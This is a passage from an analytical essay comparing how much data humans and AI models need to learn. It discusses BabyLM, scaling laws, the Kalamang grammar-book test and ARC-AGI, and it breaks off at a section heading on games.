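The large totals are misleading because sensory data is highly redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives billions of bits and learns almost nothing. Zheng and Meister give an example from experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Lines in nature run in all directions across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only lines within a 40-degree range, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. If a kitten's brain learned the new range perfectly, it acquired log2(180/40) bits, or about two. This covers only simple statistics of a scene. A child learns much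 more from looking, such as which things fall over and what a face expresses, and nobody has a good estimate of how many bits that is. Text is redundant too, but the correction is known and small. English carries about one bit per character, so a four-character token holds about 4 bits instead of 16.

Patel instead converts sensory input into tokens, and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. A total of 100 billion would be about 260 tokens for every waking second. The LessWrong author thinks a child's non-verbal tokens plausibly match or exceed a frontier model's training corpus, but to match a corpus of 40 trillion tokens by age 12, the child would need to receive about 200,000 a second. The author's supporting calculation is in bits, so it does not establish the claim about tokens.

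Patel and Byrnes both point to people who lack a sense. Byrnes recalled, without double-checking, that more than 99% of sensory data is visual. Yet people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. If someone can lose 99% of what is counted as data and still learn as well, the number of bits cannot measure what matters for learning.

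This shows that people don't need large amounts of visual data, but not that they learn only from words. A blind child learns by touch that objects are solid, keep their shape and fall when dropped, and a few bits of data from touch may teach what a sighted child learns from millions of bits from sight. A language model has to work out such facts from written descriptions. So counting only words leaves out data that helps the child, though nobody knows how much. Byrnes also wants the machine's total to include the images used to train frontier models, to make the comparison fair.

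### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles using its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total comes to about 7 million hours, roughly 330,000 times the teenager's practice, and Tesla's comes to about 330 million hours, roughly 17 million times the teenager's practice.

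The teenager has also spent 16 years, or about 93,000 waking hours, learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Counting those hours reduces the ratios to about 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. Patel also allows for this earlier learning and still puts the difference at 1,000 to 10,000 times, a range that includes only the Tesla figure. Both figures are rough, because companies don't train on every mile their cars drive, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

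Byrnes accepts that comparing practice hours alone is unfair, and proposes a comparison that holds the data fixed. Developers would let a general learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then give it 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He says no existing algorithm would learn to drive this way. If one could, he argues, someone would already have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

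The LessWrong author replied that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could plausibly learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, and put the chance at 60%. The network might be too big for a car's computer, which would explain why companies use small networks and vast amounts of data. But two years of driving is hundreds of times more than 30 hours, so the reply does not meet Byrnes's condition, and its author agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. The fact that nobody has done it supports Byrnes less than his comparison does, because an experiment on that scale would be expensive, and a company that wants a working product has reason to collect more driving data instead.

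Frank's work on language shows how much the starting point of a count matters. He fitted a model of word learning to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power κ. If each hour of listening were worth the same, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

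Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly as much as a three-year-old has heard, and their κ stayed near 1. The result means that a child's data efficiency depends heavily on the age at which the examiner starts counting. It does not establish that children have a better learning algorithm, since their brains also mature with age, and results from such small models are weak evidence of what a frontier model can learn from a prompt.

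### Games without familiar cues

Researchers can test how much people rely on earlier knowledge by making it useless. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple platform game in which the player collects a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then changed how the game looked but not its underlying structure. Each version had 120 players, recruited online, and nobody could play twice. The players knew to finish quickly using the arrow keys, but they did not know the goal.

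Players took 1.8 minutes on average to finish the original game. When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures of keys, spikes and ladders, the average rose to 4.3 minutes. Nearly all players of the original went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 who saw blocks did. Hiding the blocks among many meaningless ones raised the average to 7.7 minutes. The average was 7.6 minutes when every platform and ladder had a different texture, so that players could not generalise from one to the next. When all these cues were masked at once, people took about 20 minutes and died about 40 times, compared with 3.3 times in the original. Their movements became almost random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to more than double the pay.

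To check whether disguising a game simply makes it harder for any player, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement-learning agent that had learned nothing beforehand. Masking the meanings, the objects or the cues about where one can walk and climb made no significant difference to the agent. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network builds in an assumption of visual similarity. So most of the human slowdown came from being unable to use prior knowledge.

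Those priors don't explain the whole gap. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with normal graphics and 6,500 with disguised ones, while the agent needed about 4 million either way. The disguise cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Masking everything in the larger game made people take 11 times as long, but they still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. The remaining gap could come from the priors that weren't masked or from a better way of learning, and the experiment can't separate the two.

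Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In a game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### A machine with human-like priors

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, ran the opposite experiment and built human-like priors into a program called EMPA. These priors are that the world contains objects of different kinds, that some of them are agents with goals, and that objects affect each other only on contact. As EMPA plays a game, it infers the rules that best explain what has happened and seeks out contacts it has not yet observed. It plans its moves by simulating the game under those rules.

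Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 Atari-style games, all drawn as plain coloured blocks so that the graphics gave no clues. They scored learning by how many levels a player completed and how few steps it took. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and was sometimes better. DDQN, a standard deep-learning agent, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two.

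EMPA had help that people did not. It received a list of objects and their positions, while people had to find them on the screen. It also considered only rules that fit a restricted version of the language in which the games were written. For a game with ten kinds of object, that language allows more than 3.6 × 10^37 sets of rules. This is about 2^125, so about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could in principle pick out the right set. A learner that starts from raw pixels with no such list needs far more evidence. Tsividis and colleagues say it remains open whether their approach would work where its assumptions fit the world less closely.

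A commenter on LessWrong cited this work to support the claim that priors explain human efficiency. Byrnes answered that the post was about deep learning and that EMPA does not use it. EMPA does show that suitable assumptions can let a program learn such games as fast as people do, provided it also explores and plans well. It failed at many games when Tsividis and colleagues weakened either ability. But people wrote EMPA's assumptions by hand, so its success does not show whether a neural network could learn them from data, or how much data that would take.

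### Evolution's share

People who think the usual comparison is unfair often answer that human priors came from evolution, which was humanity's pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small for that. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome would actually fit into less than one gigabyte, since it has about 3 billion letters from a four-letter alphabet, and this strengthens his point. He thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good signals for what to learn, but the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

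Patel's argument rules out a genome that stores finished knowledge the way a model's weights do, but not a small inheritance that saves a lot of data. EMPA's assumptions show how much data a small set can save. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies have some notion of objects by two months, and that hiding objects slowed players more than hiding what the objects were. That fits the idea that people inherit or very quickly acquire the most useful priors, although babies have already had two months of visual experience by then.

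An examiner who wants to include evolution can count either the data it used or the data it passed on. The LessWrong author describes each organism's lifetime as one trial in a process that has run for hundreds of millions of years, and by that count people would look extremely inefficient. A child inherits at most about 6 billion bits through the genome, some 50,000 times less than a corpus of 20 trillion tokens. Counting only what was passed on makes more sense for a test of learners, since neither a child nor a freshly initialised network can use data that left no trace in it. By the same reasoning, a pretrained model's corpus can be treated as its inheritance. The examiner would then count only the data the model needs afterwards, such as the experts' examples that Patel complains about.

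### Replay and imagined practice

A learner can go over the same experience many times, or practise in imagination. EfficientZero V2, a program the LessWrong author discusses, learns a model of a video game, uses it to plan, and reanalyses its old games as it improves. With about two hours of real play per game, its average score across 26 Atari games was above the human baseline. It beat the human score on 15 of them but failed badly on some of the others, including one where it scored 100 and people scored about 70,000.

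Whether EfficientZero V2 is data-efficient depends on whether replay counts as data. Byrnes argues for counting it, using the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trained on 40 million games against itself. Suppose someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the other 39,999,900 internally. Byrnes says he would find this interesting but would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

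People replay experience too, but Byrnes points out that someone playing chess in their head is not paying attention to much else, so human replay replaces new data rather than adding to it. Imagining 40 million games would take 114 years, even at one game a minute for 16 hours a day. One commenter suggested that the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster. Byrnes did not find that plausible but did not give his reasons there.

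Text raises the same problem. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text each time, according to the LessWrong author. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child meets, limited the size of the training set but not the number of passes through it, as *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out. A model can therefore stay within the limit and still read each word many more times than a child would hear it.

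For Byrnes, what to count depends on the purpose of the count. A developer with plenty of computing power but little fresh data should count only the fresh data. Someone who wants to know whether a machine learns as people do should also count every replayed or imagined example. An examiner can report both figures, and a large difference would show that the machine is saving fresh data by replaying or imagining many more examples.

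### Choosing what to learn from

Children also choose much of their data. *The Trap of the Three Buckets*, an essay on why people need so few examples, describes dropping a spoon as a child's experiment on gravity, sound and the reactions of adults. A language model in pretraining can't choose the text it is trained on.

Being able to choose examples can, by itself, greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose a dial has 1,024 settings, and a machine starts working at some setting above the lowest. A learner who can try any setting can start in the middle, halve the range each time, and find the switching point in 10 tries. A learner who only sees the results of randomly chosen settings must wait until the settings on both sides of the switching point have come up, which takes about 1,500 examples on average. The two learners reason equally well and start with the same knowledge,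 but the first needs only about 1/150 as much data.

Having someone else arrange the data seems to help much less than letting the learner choose it. Frank notes that parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and that presenting text to language models in order of age or difficulty has not improved them. A learner can choose the example that would settle its current uncertainty, but nobody arranging a corpus in advance can know which example that will be.

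If an examiner gives a person and a machine the same fixed set of examples, neither can choose what to try next. That is reasonable if the test measures what a learner can extract from given data. But if people need so little data partly because they know what to try next, the machine has to be free to choose its own examples, and the examiner has to count each one it asks for.

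## Tests that limit the data a system may learn from

An examiner can test data efficiency directly by limiting the data and seeing how much a system learns from it. With a language model, developers can either train a new network from random weights on a small corpus or give a finished model unfamiliar material in its prompt. The BabyLM Challenge is the main example of training on a small corpus. In the best-known prompt test, a model must translate Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, using one grammar book.

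### The rules of the BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, BabyLM's organisers have invited researchers to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the fourth round. A model in the Strict track may train on up to 100 million words, and one in the Strict-Small track on up to 10 million. The organisers supply a corpus made up mostly of conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and a simplified version of Wikipedia, but entrants can replace it with other text of the same length.

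In the first two rounds, a model could train on its corpus any number of times. The organisers found in 2024 that more passes raised the scores, which favoured teams with more computing power. They also judged that no child hears every sentence hundreds of times. Since 2025, a Strict model may process at most a billion words in total, counting repeats, and a Strict-Small model at most 100 million, which usually means ten passes. The limits apply to words rather than tokens because, as *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out, one word can become several tokens. The organisers don't limit computing power, partly because, by some estimates, entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain.

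Ten passes through the training data is still a generous limit. The organisers of the early rounds defended repeated passes by arguing that people can keep learning from memories of what they have heard. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reply in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that nobody has justified this assumption, and that a child hears each sentence only once.

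An entrant may also use a larger model as a teacher. The teacher's text counts towards the word limit. The entrant may not use the teacher's weights or internal activations to train the new model, and may use its output probabilities only if the words the teacher trained on are counted too. These rules prevent an entrant from training a small model on a large model's activations and claiming that it needed little data. But an entrant can still train on text that a large model wrote and count only the words in that text. The winner of the 2024 round took a third of its training text from Cosmopedia, a collection that a language model generated.

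### What models learn from 100 million words

BabyLM's main test of grammar, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the keys on the table are old" and "the keys on the table is old". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that the 2026 round also tests everyday knowledge, keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, and performance on standard language tasks after further training. Separate tests compare models with people's reading times and with the ages at which children learn words.

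The best BLiMP scores Bazin and colleagues found were 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score around 90%, and their pooled answers reach 96%. One of the small models described in the previous section scored 80.5% on a test of this kind after training on about 300 billion tokens, so a design made for small corpora can learn much of English grammar from a tiny fraction of the usual data. Part of the advantage comes from training the winning model, GPT-BERT, to fill gaps using the words on both sides as well as to predict the next word. A GPT-2 network, which only predicts the next word, scored 75% after training on the same quantity of text.

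The models do much worse on grammar that is rare in everyday speech. Turning "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question means moving the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that moved the first "is" would produce "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on child-sized corpora don't reliably follow the main-clause rule, and score barely above chance on question formation whether trained on 10 million words or 50 million. Children have adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

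Models also learn little about the world from these corpora. In EWoK, which tests everyday knowledge, a model again chooses between two options. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest score in the Strict track at the time of writing, 59.54%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) relies less on EWoK than on BLiMP because EWoK results seem noisier.

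Progress between rounds has been uneven. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no Strict entry in 2025 beat the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. The best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best version of the baseline. In Strict-Small, the winning entry beat the baseline by 58.3 to 57.3.

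Two GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words, one on conversations with children and the other on Wikipedia, had the same BLiMP score. Bazin and colleagues argue that the kind of language should matter if the models learned as children do. However, researchers still debate how much speech addressed to children matters to children's learning, and such speech may help with things that BLiMP doesn't measure, such as connecting words to objects.

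### Whether BabyLM shows the gap closing

Abram Demski says that BabyLM changed his mind about data efficiency. He had thought that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, might be unable to represent human concepts, so that a model had to memorise many cases where a person could learn one generalisation. If so, no transformer trained on a human-sized corpus should have reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. As he understood it, BabyLM models had reached that level with small changes to the design and repeated passes over the data. The teams had small budgets, so he thinks a larger effort could plausibly reach the level of GPT-4 or higher on the same amount of data. He thinks companies have not closed the gap with human data efficiency because they had easier ways to improve their models.

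Benson-Tilsen answered, "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" He took the result to mean that a model given the data a human gets performs far worse than a human.

The evidence supports Demski's claim about grammar. According to Charpentier and colleagues, some 2025 entries scored about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, though they fell short of both Llama and people on the broader language tasks. Transformers therefore don't need trillions of words to learn most English grammar. His extrapolation to GPT-4 has much less support, because GPT-4's main advantages over GPT-2 are in knowledge, reasoning and learning from the prompt, and BabyLM models show little sign of these. In the 2025 Strict tracks, entries that used more computing power also did not clearly score higher. But all those entries were small, and nobody has reported spending a frontier company's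 budget on training with 100 million words, so Demski's proposal remains untested.

### The prediction about 300 times less data

Benson-Tilsen put his side of the argument as a prediction that, within the next few years, language models trained on 300 times less data probably would not perform as well as current ones. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less. He meant that a model trained on ten times as many books as a smart, well-read person reads by age 40 would not match a modern flagship model.

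Simple arithmetic shows why he revised the number. Suppose the flagship trained on 20 trillion tokens, a word is 1.3 tokens, and a book has 100,000 words. A corpus 300 times smaller than the flagship's holds about 51 billion words, or 510,000 books. If that is ten times what one person has read, the person has read 51,000 books, or more than three a day since birth. With a corpus 3,000 times smaller, the person has read about 5,100 books, which is still one every three days. Someone who reads a book a week from age 10 to 40 reads about 1,560. Ten times that is roughly 2 billion tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the flagship's corpus.

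The revision makes the prediction safer, because a machine is less likely to succeed with a smaller corpus. If Benson-Tilsen had changed the number after a model succeeded with 300 times less data, his critics could fairly have accused him of changing the test to save his prediction. But no model had succeeded that way when he changed it, and he explained what he had meant to say.

The prediction also needs a definition of "perform at the level of". A flagship model can supply an enormous number of facts, and no system can learn a fact that its corpus neither states nor implies. A machine that learned perfectly from 15,000 books would therefore fail any examination on the rest of the web. That failure would be misleading, because the missing facts have nothing to do with how well the machine learns. BabyLM's organisers faced the same problem when they added new tasks in 2025, and they left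 out any that a model could not reasonably learn from their corpus.

A fairer test would supply the necessary facts with each question and examine how the model uses them. It would also specify which flagship model to match, because a better one becomes the "current" flagship every few months. If someone used a teacher model or text written by another model, the examiner would have to decide whether to count the data used to train that other model too. Such a test would still leave out much of what makes a flagship useful, so Benson-Tilsen might reasonably say that a model that passed had not matched one.

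### How much data a bigger network can save

Demski's other reason for optimism is that larger models need less data. Patel's scaling law gives an estimate of how much less. In it, L is the loss (the prediction error), N the number of parameters, or weights, and D the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the network 1% larger must therefore use about 1% less data. The parameter term, A/N^α, then falls by about α per cent, while the data term, B/D^β, rises by about β per cent. The budget is optimally divided when these two changes cancel:

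α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

This is why the parameter term is β/α times the data term at the optimum, as Patel's argument requires. An infinitely large network removes the parameter term, and the data needed for the same loss then falls by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

A and B cancel out, so only the exponents matter. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 in 2022, which reduce the data needed by a factor of about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the law in 2024 and found exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a factor of about 7. With DeepMind's exponents, a model that needed 20 trillion tokens could manage with about 2.4 trillion if its network were infinitely large. That is still about 18,000 times the 100 million words a child has heard by age 12.

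In *the sample efficiency black hole*, Patel says that different constants would not change the nature of this result. He is right unless the exponents are very different from the fitted values. If α and β are equal, the saving is 2^(1/β), so a thousandfold saving would require both to be about 0.1, but they are around 0.3 in both fits.

The starting point matters more, because the calculation assumes that the developer divided the budget optimally, and companies often train smaller networks on more text because small networks are cheaper to run. These networks have a large parameter term, so making them bigger would save more data. For example, if a company uses 65 times as many tokens per parameter as is optimal, the possible saving rises to a factor of about 140 with DeepMind's exponents and about 115 with Epoch's. Patel's factor of ten understates how much data a larger network could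 save when the original model is small and heavily trained, but even 140 is far below the thousands to millions by which he thinks people are ahead.

A more basic problem with applying the law to people is that it describes how well a model predicts the next token, which people do worse than language models. A person would have a high loss by this measure but could still learn a trade or follow a legal argument, so nobody can use the curve to estimate how much data a machine would need to match them. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so two models with the same loss can differ in ability if one has memorised more facts and the other reasons better. The derivation shows that making current models bigger cannot by itself greatly reduce the data they need to reach a given loss, but it doesn't show how far ahead people are.

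### Training with little data and plenty of computing power

The law also describes one particular way of training, and researchers have started to look for better ones. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited models to 200 million tokens but did not limit computing power. With the standard recipe, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually made the models worse because they overfitted, learning the details of their training text at the expense of general patterns. So at this scale, the standard recipe doesn't even achieve the saving that the formula predicts for an infinitely large network.

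The researchers found two improvements. The first was to tune regularisation, which discourages overfitting, separately for each size of network, which kept the loss falling as the networks grew. The second was to train several models separately and combine their predictions, which lowered the loss further than enlarging a single network. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the two methods together, even with unlimited computing power. The gains held with more data and on benchmarks of ability, which partly answers the objection that loss does not measure ability.

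FeedBagel's *NanoGPT Slowrun Achieves 10x Data Efficiency Breakthrough in Language Model Training* relays a larger claim, that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. FeedBagel is a news aggregator, so the claim deserves less weight than the published experiments.

These results support Demski's view that companies have not yet tried hard to use less data, but they fall well short of showing that the whole gap will close. Nobody has shown that the 5.17-fold saving can be multiplied by the 8.5-fold saving from an infinitely large network. If it could, the combined saving would be about 44-fold. In a comparison with people, Byrnes would also count every repeated pass over the data.

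### Learning a language from one grammar book

Tanzer and colleagues introduced the Kalamang test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). They chose Kalamang because the web contained almost none of it, so a model was unlikely to know it already. They gave models several hundred pages of reference material, including a linguist's grammar, and asked them to translate sentences into and out of Kalamang. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

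The best models scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model, which could hold the whole book in its prompt, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as that person. An unusual strength of the comparison is that the person and the model learned from the same pages, but it depends on one person, who may have been much better or worse than average at learning languages.

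*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) tests models' apparent ability to use a language after reading a description of it. A grammar book contains explanations, such as how the language marks possession, along with example sentences and their translations. When Aycock and colleagues separated the two, they found that almost all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. They also got comparable results by training a conventional translation model on such examples without the explanations. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

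Whether this makes the original result a false pass depends on what the test was meant to measure. The result stands if the test was meant to show whether a model can learn to translate from little material, since one book's example sentences are very little data. But translation scores are poor evidence of whether a model can learn a rule from an explanation and apply it, as a student does, because a model can raise its scores without using the explanations. An examiner could test that ability better with sentences that depend on a rule the book explains but never illustrates. It would also help to give some people only the explanations and others only the examples, because people may rely on the examples too.

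The test becomes less useful with time. The grammar is available online, so a newer model may have read it during pretraining, and a high score would no longer show what the model had learned from the prompt. Repeating the experiment requires another language with almost no presence on the web, or an invented one.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

BabyLM tests a training method. The network starts with random weights, so whatever it learns comes from the corpus and the assumptions its designers built in. The Kalamang test examines a finished model that has already been trained on trillions of tokens, including other grammars and translations between many other languages. That training is part of the model's prior when it starts on Kalamang, just as a first language and years of schooling are part of an adult student's.

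BabyLM models could not attempt the Kalamang test. Charpentier and colleagues considered replacing some of their evaluations with prompts, but found that models trained on so little data did not reliably learn from what was in the prompt. They cite earlier research in which the parts of a network needed for in-context learning, the ability to learn from a few examples in the prompt, developed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about two to four times as much text as a Strict model may process, even counting repeats.

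A frontier model can learn quickly from a grammar book even though its training method would work badly with only as many words as a child encounters. Patel's million-fold comparison is about the training method, which BabyLM tests. Amodei would put more weight on what the trained model can learn from its prompt.

Neither design tests Patel's better argument, that a pretrained model needs examples from hundreds of experts for each skill developers add. To test it, an examiner would have to let developers train a finished model further on a fixed number of examples of a new skill, then compare the model with an educated person who learns from the same examples.

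## Tests built from unfamiliar puzzles and games

Another way to test learning is to invent tasks that no learner has met before. The longest-running attempt is the ARC-AGI series. It began in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of coloured grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published with a definition of intelligence. Chollet later co-founded the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which released a harder set of puzzles in 2025 and a set of games in 2026.

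### Chollet's definition

Chollet argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. In slightly simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [w × θ × GD / (P + E)]

The tasks are whatever range the examiner cares about. θ is the level of skill that the system has to reach on a task, and w is how much that task matters. The other three terms all refer to the shortest computer program that would perform the task at level θ:

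- P, for priors, is the share of that program that the system can already supply before it starts training on the task.
- E, for experience, is the share that training supplies and the system did not already have. An example that tells the system nothing new adds nothing to E.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share that is still missing once someone has the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. If the final exam only repeats the training examples, GD is zero.

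Suppose two systems reach the same skill on one task after the same training. GD is 0.6, and the training supplies a tenth of the solution to each system. The first system's priors supply two tenths of the solution, so its score is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1), or 2. The second system's priors supply half, so its score is 0.6/(0.5 + 0.1), or 1. The first system scores twice as high, but an observer who sees only the training and the result cannot tell the two apart.

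Nobody can compute this score for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, and nobody can tell by inspecting a brain or a neural network how much of the solution it already contains. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, also doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

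The ARC-AGI tests therefore measure skill directly and try to hold the other terms steady. They limit experience by giving only a few examples, and keep generalisation difficulty high by making every puzzle different. The examiner does not measure priors, because every puzzle is supposed to need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people and machines are both assumed to have. This includes simple geometry, counting, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

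The tests do not count pretraining. Everything a finished language model learned from trillions of tokens belongs in P, which could be far larger than a person's core knowledge. If the model has also practised on thousands of similar puzzles, it may score as well as a person while being much less intelligent by Chollet's definition. The formula also leaves out computing power.

### One puzzle

Here is a simplified example from one of the public puzzles, where dots are black squares, G is green and Y is yellow:

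```
Input            Output
. . G . .        . . G . .
. G . G .        . G Y G .
. . G . .        . . G . .
```

Several rules fit. The yellow square could go at the centre of each green shape, in any black square with green on all four sides, or in any area the green squares enclose. In another example, every black square inside a larger green loop turns yellow, which rules out the first two rules. In a third, a green line bends but never closes, and nothing changes. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce the entire output grid with every square correct. Current scoring allows two attempts per grid.

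Solving the puzzle requires no arithmetic or vocabulary, but it does require the idea of an inside and an outside. The first example shows that green squares touching only at their corners still count as a closed boundary. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, people need about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from version 1 and about 300 seconds for one from version 2, where several rules apply at once or in sequence.

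### How machines came to solve the grid puzzles

In the first public competition, in 2020, the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. The program tried enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, such as "rotate" and "fill", until one reproduced the examples. Language models did worse. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o with far more data and computing power. This was good evidence that predicting more text did not by itself produce whatever the puzzles require.

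The first of three methods that changed the results was test-time training, which lifted the best score in the 2024 competition to 53.5% on the private puzzles of version 1. For each new puzzle, the system holds back one of the example pairs and trains on predicting it from the others. It adds rotated, reflected and recoloured copies and adjusts its weights on all this material before answering, so it literally learns from the puzzle.

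The second method was training on synthetic data. Developers wrote programs or prompted language models to produce large numbers of new puzzles. A team from Nvidia combined this with test-time training to win the 2025 competition. Its 4-billion-parameter model solved 24% of version 2's private puzzles, and ARC Prize reports a cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

The third was the reasoning model, which writes out hypotheses and checks them against the examples before answering. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on version 1 in December 2024, and 87.5% when allowed about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI later told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview model on 75% of the version 1 dataset. In early 2025, reasoning models still scored in the low single digits on version 2. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 98% of version 1, and its Gemini 3 Deep Think had solved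 about 85% of version 2.

The ARC Prize Foundation does not think these scores reflect learning alone. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The private puzzles would still be new, but the training data would contain puzzles very similar to each one. The foundation thinks something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle given only as numbers, wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt did not mention colours or name the test.

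This shows that the model was trained on ARC-AGI material, though not how much practice it had, since the colour code appears in many public discussions and programs. Even so, it undermines the assumption about priors, because a model that recognises the format can use more than core knowledge to solve a puzzle. A separate question is whether solvers find the intended rule or another pattern that gives the same answer.

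### Small models trained only on the puzzles

Other researchers used no pretraining. One network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, solved about 76% of version 1's public evaluation puzzles, and a cheaper one solved 44%. Hu and colleagues, in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), treated each puzzle as a task of turning one picture into another. They trained networks of the kind used to recognise images, the main one with 18 million parameters, and reached 60.4% by combining several networks.

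These models learned from very little data. Version 1 has 800 public puzzles, with fewer than five pairs of grids each on average. Even if every grid were the maximum 30 by 30, the puzzles would contain at most about 7 million squares in total. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens is nearly three million times larger. So a system can infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples without having read the web.

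However, much of the saving comes from what the designers built in. Hu and colleagues placed each grid at different positions and sizes on a larger canvas to teach the network that a shape stays the same when it moves or grows. Together with a design that represents positions in two dimensions, these visual assumptions roughly doubled the accuracy. The researchers also trained the network on extra examples generated by programs that a person had written, one for each of 400 training puzzles. Each program contains its puzzle's rule, so the extra examples depended on a person already knowing the answers.

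In Chollet's terms, the designers moved part of the solution from experience (E) to priors (P). The recoloured copies used in test-time training do the same thing. The designers had seen from the puzzles that colours are usually interchangeable, and training on the copies gives the system that knowledge. EMPA, the game-playing program, gained its efficiency in a similar way, from hand-written, human-like priors.

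A fair test of whether the learning itself is efficient would keep the model's design and change the puzzles. Results on such tests are poor. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, described in *Less is More* (2025), has only 7 million parameters. It solved 45% of version 1 but 8% of version 2, which has the same format and relies on the same core knowledge. The small models therefore learn one family of rules from little data. People also start with core knowledge, but they can use it to learn to cook and to drive without being redesigned for each task.

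The public set is also a weaker test than a private one. Its answers are online, so a network could train on them. Even if it doesn't, a designer who tries twenty variants of a model and keeps the one that scores highest has fitted the design to those puzzles.

### From puzzles to games

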